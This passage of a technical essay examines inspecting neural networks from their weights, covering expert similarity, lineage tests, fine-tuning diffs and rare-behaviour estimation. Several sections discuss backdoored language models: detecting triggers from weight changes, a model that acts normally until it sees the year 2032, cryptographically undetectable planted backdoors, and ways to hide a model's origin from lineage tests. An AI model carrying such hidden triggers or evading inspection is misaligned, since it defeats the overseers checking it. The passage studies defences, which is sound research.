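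Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One output feature promotes positive words such as "good" when a negation like "not" occurs together with an expectation of negative words. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. The activation predicted from only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activation, which rose to 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

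They chose this example for its clarity, but many other features were also easy to approximate. In three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most features' activations with a correlation above 0.75, again counting only inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. The full decomposition is exact, but a person can read only a small part of it, which gives an approximation.

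The method also exposed a flaw in a digit classifier trained without added noise. Its eigenvectors relied on pixels near the edge of the image, which fewer than 1% of the training images use. Pearce and colleagues used the weights alone to design a pattern for these pixels that made the classifier misread digits. Tests on ordinary images would rarely have revealed this weakness.

Decomposing a block requires a meaningful output direction r. In a shallow image classifier, the classes provide these directions. For the language models, Pearce and colleagues found them with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split activations into features. Those activations come from running the models on text, so the language results didn't depend on weights alone. The exact decomposition also doesn't apply to the SiLU blocks of most current language models.

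In late 2026, researchers also had language models read weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model a network's weights as text, without letting it run the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the approach with Claude. In one task, Claude must work out what kind of text a small character-level model was trained on and which of its 24 attention heads copy from earlier repetitions. Claude can analyse the weights with Python but may not run any component on inputs. The task supplies only the middle of the model. If that excludes E and U, Claude can't use vocabulary projection.

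### Reading experts from text

In an attention head, a single matrix W_VO links inputs to outputs. An expert has no such matrix, because the effect of each neuron depends on its gate. *The Expert Strikes Back* therefore identifies what experts do by running text through the model. For each expert, it finds the 20 passages where the expert contributes most to the token vector, measured as the router weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model then writes a one-sentence label based on these passages and the tokens that the expert's output promotes.

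A second language model tested each label by using it to separate ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were active. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed passages and false alarms, was above 0.8 for most experts in the tested layers of three models. One label described an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *The Expert Strikes Back* also calls vocabulary projections noisy in early layers, and in those layers it relies mainly on which tokens the router sends to each expert.

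A further test used new sentences written to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer to the expected word. But OLMoE selects only eight of 64 experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for random selection. The difference between the two sets of sentences is evidence that the labels describe when experts are used, but weaker evidence that they describe what experts compute.

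In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied transformers with mostly zero weights and found short text descriptions that held up on new text for 12–31% of the weights. They removed a weight and observed which predictions changed, so the method requires running the network even though it describes individual weights.

### Testing whether models share an ancestor

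We can also answer some questions from weights without knowing what the components do, such as whether one model descends from another. Zhu and colleagues devised a faster test for this than their one with shuffled copies. It matches the up rows of two models by cosine similarity and checks whether the matched neurons tend to be in the same position. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely, so the test gives an exact p-value without running the models on any text.

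Among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, the test detected all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 trained on hundreds of billions of additional tokens. The test also supported the view that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B.

Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the problem by multiplying a block's output matrix by its input matrix. Like WᵀW, this product doesn't change when the neurons are reordered, and it also doesn't change when a neuron's paired weights are rescaled. They subtract the part of the product proportional to the identity matrix, because independently trained models also share it. The lineage score is the average cosine between what remains in the two models' matching blocks.

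For small GPT-2 models, descendants made by fine-tuning, pruning or quantization had lineage scores of at least 0.855, while unrelated models scored at most 0.004. In a test with Llama 2, its chat version scored 0.995 and CodeLlama scored 0.336, while seven independently trained models scored at most 0.0004. Shuffling the neurons of four public fine-tuned models lowered the plain cosine similarity between their weights and the originals' by 0.93 to 0.99 but did not change their lineage scores.

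Distilled models, which start from random weights and learn to imitate another model's outputs, scored only 0.002. This fits the method's purpose, because a distilled model inherits no weights. These models are a weak example of similar behaviour with unrelated weights, though, because distillation raised agreement on the most likely next token by only 1.4 percentage points.

Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the token vectors would destroy the lineage score, but they argue that the learned scaling factors in normalization steps prevent such a rotation from preserving the model's function. Li and Shen, however, move these factors into the following matrices before rotating, and someone hiding a model's origin could do the same. An investigator would then have to estimate and undo the rotation before computing the score. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) warns more generally that methods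 that reduce weights to coarse summary statistics can fail to tell models apart.

### Finding directions that fine-tuning added

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can also reveal what training changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the old weights from the new ones to get Δ. They apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. For example, if Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), fine-tuning made the layer add three times the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate, so the output direction is (0, 1) and the strength is 3. Hameed and colleagues used the input side of Δ to estimate Σ, but Zhong and Raghunathan use the output side, keeping the 20 strongest output directions of Δ for the attention output matrix and for the down matrix in each layer.

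Up to this point, the method uses only weights. To find unusual inputs, it then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine between the token vectors and each direction. It flags any later input whose cosine with a direction falls outside that direction's range. In eight of nine backdoor settings, it flagged 93–100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

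In the ninth setting, the method flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the ordinary conversations contained the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which would have widened the normal range. Detection was much better with different trigger words. So the calibration data can determine whether the method finds the backdoor, even when the directions come from the weights.

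The false-alarm rate also depends on how much text has been sampled. If the samples come in random order from the same source, the chance that sample n sets a new high or low for a given direction is 2/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the chance of at least one false alarm on sample n is at most 2,560/n. This bound falls to 1% only at 256,000 samples, although the measured rates were already below 1% before then.

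Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown effects of fine-tuning in versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected the ones with the most extreme cosines for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise them. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

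Here each direction is interpreted from activations, so it can be described only if the conversations activate it. Zhong and Raghunathan note that this kind of audit can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger. The number of directions is also a poor measure of how much fine-tuning data covered a topic. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning data, but no summary mentioned politics.

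## What agreement would justify when inspecting a network without inputs

Suppose someone measures weight similarity and output similarity in a few layers of a model and finds that they agree. They would now like to inspect the other layers, or the next model, by weights alone. That step depends on four assumptions:

1. The two scores also agree in layers and models where nobody has measured both.
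2. An average over ordinary text covers the inputs that matter.
3. Components with similar outputs have similar effects on the whole network.
4. Nobody has shaped the weights to mislead an inspector.

### Whether agreement carries over

Differences in training history are the biggest obstacle to applying a result from one model to another. Lo and colleagues saw agreement in Mixtral, which is probably an upcycled model, but not in Grok-1, which was trained from scratch. Agreement in an upcycled model therefore gives little reason to expect it in a model trained from scratch. Knowing that a model was upcycled isn't enough to predict agreement either, because Qwen1.5-MoE was upcycled and its experts' weights are uncorrelated.

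The effect of architecture is harder to judge because the three models differ in several ways at once, including expert size and activation function. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model that sends each token to a single expert and none that alternates expert layers with ordinary ones. They also looked mainly at base models, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning preserves the agreement.

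Even models with the same architecture and training recipe can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared five language models that differed only in their random seed. They counted how many attention heads were needed to carry the answer when the models had to complete a sentence with the right name. By a strict criterion, some models needed two heads and others three, although all were at least 98.9% accurate. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Counting heads differs from comparing experts, but the result suggests that a measurement on one model may not hold for others trained the same way.

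Agreement between weight similarity and output similarity can vary with depth within a single model. In Mixtral's last two layers, outputs on the short text were often far more similar than the weights. Someone who checked only the middle layers would have missed this.

Applying a result from one network to another is most plausible within a large family of similar networks. Kabra and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Unterthiner et al. predicted the performance of trained networks from simple statistics of their weights, with an R² of at least 0.98. But fitting such a predictor requires measuring the performance of many networks of the same kind, and nobody has a comparable collection of large mixture-of-experts models.

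### A spot check

An inspector can replace some of this guesswork with a measurement by computing weight similarity and output similarity for a random sample of expert pairs. The inspector then reports the rank correlation, which compares the order of the pairs by weights with their order by outputs, and the number of errors at the threshold where they would act, for instance by merging two experts.

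Suppose the inspector draws 400 of the 8,128 pairs in a layer of 128 experts and finds a rank correlation of 0.6. The correlation over all 8,128 pairs is then probably between about 0.53 and 0.66. This range is valid even though pairs that share an expert are not independent, because it describes only the fixed list that the sample came from. It would be too narrow for a claim about other layers.

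A correlation of 0.6 may sound good enough to act on. Suppose the inspector plans to merge the 2% of pairs with the most similar weights, and a merge is safe only if the pair is also among the 2% with the most similar outputs. If both scores follow bell curves, we would expect roughly these numbers:

| | Outputs in the top 2% | Other outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the top 2% | 40 | 123 | 163 |
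| Other weights | 123 | 7,842 | 7,965 |

Three quarters of the planned merges would be mistakes. The weights are still informative, because 163 pairs picked at random would include only about three good ones. But the inspector could not have predicted from the correlation alone how many merges would go wrong.

A random sample of all pairs is a poor way to measure this error rate. Among 400 random pairs, only about eight would be in the top 2% by weights, and if six of those eight were mistakes, the true error rate could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. A better method is to compute the outputs for all 163 selected pairs and randomly sample the 7,965 pairs not selected by weights. If a sample of 400 of those contains no good match, the rest could still contain about 60. For merging, errors among the selected pairs matter more, because a missed match only means a smaller saving.

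Sampling pairs within a layer saves little computation, because the 400 pairs would involve nearly all 128 experts, and each expert involved has to run. For experts the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B's, comparing all 8,128 pairs of outputs adds about 3% to the computation. Sampling is worthwhile when each pair needs a run of its own, for example when the inspector replaces one expert with the other and measures how the model's predictions change.

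Sampling layers is riskier than sampling tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, and if the scores disagree in only one, a check of five random layers will miss it about 90% of the time. Given a fixed budget, I would rather see every layer tested on fewer tokens than a few layers tested on many.

### Inputs that an average leaves out

Suppose two experts give identical outputs on 99.9% of tokens and exactly opposite outputs on the other 0.1%. Their mean cosine similarity is 0.999 − 0.001, or 0.998. Two experts whose outputs differ by an angle of 3.6 degrees on every token also score 0.998. The second pair is probably safe to merge, but merging the first could be disastrous if the 0.1% includes a backdoor's trigger.

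Checking the lowest cosines as well as the average would separate these two cases if the sample contains one of the rare tokens. A sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains some. But if the experts disagree on only one token in a million, a sample of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time. When N random tokens show no disagreement, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate is below about 3/N.

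Even that conclusion holds only for text like the sample. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of testing on ordinary text from 2026 would reveal this.

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate rare behaviour before it appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted response, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the much larger number a deployed model will receive. This assumes that future queries resemble past ones. The paper also considers searching directly for inputs that cause the behaviour, but a search can find cases too rare to matter in practice and miss others that matter.

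In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied outputs that small transformers produce with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias. The other was to extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Both involve running the model.

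The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to do better than sampling by using a network's structure. Its post *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophic output that requires three independent conditions, each true for one input in a million. Finding a single example by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million inputs in total, and multiplying the three estimates gives the probability of the catastrophic output. This calculation assumes independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

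Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to plain feed-forward networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They describe the inputs by a probability distribution and calculate how each layer changes it. Suppose a neuron has the weights (3, 4) and its inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve. The weighted sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so the average output after a ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2. The sum exceeds 20 with a probability of about one in 32,000, so 10,000 samples would include no such case 73% of the time. In later layers the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe how the values depart from it.

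In some cases, for networks with four layers of 256 units, this method took less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling with that much computation would do worse than guessing zero.

These methods don't yet work for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from a bell curve much more important, and the current algorithm can't identify which ones to track. Even a successful version would need a description of the inputs, though it wouldn't run them through the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that we can learn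 how often people ask for help with homework only from data.

A weight cosine does not account for the inputs a network receives. Only the worst-case bound covers every input, but it is useful only when the weights are almost identical.

### From similar outputs to similar effects

People usually compare experts because they care about the model's predictions, but a change in an expert's output may not affect those predictions. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this in OLMoE, which uses eight experts per layer for each token. At 500 token positions in Wikipedia text, they set the outputs of the experts with the highest router weights to zero, one layer at a time, and measured the increase in loss. The table gives the average increase in nats.

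| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

An increase of 0.083 nats in loss lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 8%, and an increase of 0.431 lowers it by about 35%. In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts did little harm. In the last layer, removing one expert did as much harm as removing seven in layer 9.

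In the early layers, low similarity between two experts is poor evidence that exchanging them would matter. Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning methods often succeed because almost any choice of experts to prune is harmless there. The experiment doesn't show that every exchange would be harmless, since a wrong output could do more damage than no output.

The harm is spread unevenly across tokens, which the averages don't show. With seven experts removed from layer 15, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 nats, but for the worst 5% of tokens it was at least 2.6 nats, making the correct token about 14 times less likely. An average similarity score would give those tokens very little weight.

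Engmann and colleagues also checked whether four statistics from ordinary runs predict which experts matter: how often the router selects an expert, its average router weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much they vary. At each of 200 token positions, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage. Across three models and five layers in each, no statistic passed their test, and every average difference was below 0.23 standard deviations. So averages taken from activations can also fail to predict which experts matter, but this doesn't support using weights instead.

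There was one exception. Ranking experts by their router weight for the token in question did predict the damage in OLMoE's last layer, with a difference of 0.231 standard deviations. Engmann and colleagues count this as a real effect, but they dismiss a difference of 0.222 for the variation of activations in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer because a second statistical test gave a p-value of 0.036. The same test gave 0.019 for the OLMoE result, which is also above the corrected threshold of 0.01. The two results should probably be treated the same way, so the contrast between averages and token-by-token measurements is less clear than it looks.

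The size of a change in a layer's output isn't a reliable guide to how much harm it does, either. In both OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, removing one expert moved the token vector about 40 times as far in the last layer as in the first. But only in OLMoE was the harm sharply concentrated in the last layer.

The audit changes one token position and measures the prediction at that position, so it misses effects on later tokens. An expert that creates a massive activation could therefore seem safe to remove, even though removing it entirely would ruin the model.

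### Weights that someone has shaped

An inspector who receives a model from a stranger can't assume that nobody has tampered with the weights, as a company compressing its own model usually can. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some planted behaviour can escape every efficient inspection, even one with access to the full weights and training data. Weight similarity scores are much easier to defeat, since reordering neurons can make two experts that compute the same function look unrelated.

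The result doesn't apply to every backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of the training examples. If such training teaches the model to recognise a trigger, the same procedure can teach a defender's model to recognise it. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

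This is of limited help to someone inspecting weights alone, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko treats how to obtain them as a separate question. Reconstructing a known backdoor's rule is also different from discovering that a backdoor exists.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that analysing finished weights could be hopeless if someone had disguised them well enough. It proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. That may suit a developer, but an outside inspector usually gets only the finished model.

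### The case for weights

Supporters of weight-based inspection can fairly reply that most of these objections apply to activations too. Neither recorded activations nor an average of outputs shows a hidden response to an untested input. The Alignment Research Center therefore requires that its own methods never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule covers a network's components as well as its final outputs, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples would not count as evidence about how they behave on other inputs.

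There are also practical reasons to inspect a network without inputs. Developers often release a model's weights but not its training data, so an outsider has to guess what text to try. Zhong and Raghunathan designed their monitoring method for this situation. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which analyses a model that links images and text, points out that methods based on activations need large datasets such as ImageNet. The choice of calibration text can also change which experts a compression method keeps, whereas a score computed from weights does not depend on that text.

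If we trust a weight cosine because it matched output similarity on Wikipedia text, then it is evidence about outputs on text like Wikipedia, even though the cosine itself doesn't depend on the text. Relying on agreement therefore loses much of the advantage of not needing text. That independence is a real advantage only for methods that derive results about outputs directly from the weights, such as worst-case bounds or the exact decomposition of bilinear blocks.

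Weights and activations can also give different information about the same component. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces how features, which are directions that respond to particular patterns, influence one another in a language model. For the prompt "The team completed all", it compares connections found from the weights with those found by running the prompt. Two strong connections into one late feature appeared in both. Running the prompt also revealed connections that depended on the earlier words, which could not be identified from the weights alone. The tokens most strongly connected to that feature by weight, including "Penh" and "Gaulle", were unrelated to when it was active, because its input came mainly from another feature. Reading only the token list would therefore have misled an analyst, who would have done better to follow the connections between features.

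### How much agreement each use needs

How much agreement is needed depends on the purpose. The uses below are ordered from least to most demanding.

| Use | What the weights must get right | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which pairs to test on text | Do better than chance | Wasted tests |
| Deciding how many experts each layer gets | Rank the layers' averages correctly | A less efficient model |
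| Choosing merges, then testing the merged model | Make few errors at the threshold | A failed merge that tests may catch |
| Merging without further tests | Agree on all the text the model will meet | Unnoticed damage |
| Certifying that a behaviour can't occur | Give a guarantee for every input | False assurance |

Even modest agreement between weight similarity and output similarity is useful for screening. In the example with 128 experts, testing the 163 pairs with the most similar weights finds about 40 good matches, compared with about three if the pairs are chosen at random. If the weights turn out to be uninformative, the inspector loses only the time spent on the tests.

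Planning the number of experts per layer requires agreement between averages, not between individual pairs. Lo and colleagues suggest using more experts in deep layers, where the experts differ most, and fewer in the last layer. To test this, they trained six models with 24 layers and 3.6 billion parameters. One had experts in every layer, and each of the others had an ordinary feed-forward block in one layer, at a different depth. Performance gradually fell as the ordinary block moved deeper, then improved slightly when it was in the last layer. This fits their suggestion, but with only one model per position, the slight improvement could be luck. In OLMoE, removing experts did the most harm in the last layer, so the advice may not suit every model.

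An inspector deciding whether to merge needs the error count from the spot check, because most merges can be bad even when the correlation is good. Testing the merged model afterwards catches some mistakes, but only on the tasks tested. Without that test, all four assumptions would need to hold, and Mixtral's heat maps don't come close to establishing them.

Certification needs a different kind of evidence altogether. He and colleagues worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about how a network computes, with a probability of error of at most α. They show that the average number of trials is at least

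log(1/α) / D*

where D* is the information that each trial gives, on average, to distinguish the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that swapping in the activations of certain attention heads changes the model's answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, D* is 0.017, and an error probability of 5% requires at least 179 trials. If the true rate is 91%, it requires at least 5,200.

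He and colleagues used this approach on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims about which components carry an answer, and 89% of the certifications took about as many trials as they had predicted. They tested these claims by intervening in running models on particular tasks, so the results don't rule out unknown triggers.

The formula also shows why rare disagreements are hard to exclude by testing. To certify that two experts disagree on fewer than one token in a million, an inspector needs at least three million tokens, because each token on which the experts agree supplies only about a millionth of a nat of evidence. If the experts disagree only on inputs that the tests can never include, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough. A weight cosine has the same problem whenever networks with the same score can behave differently, as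 two gated experts can even at a cosine of 1.
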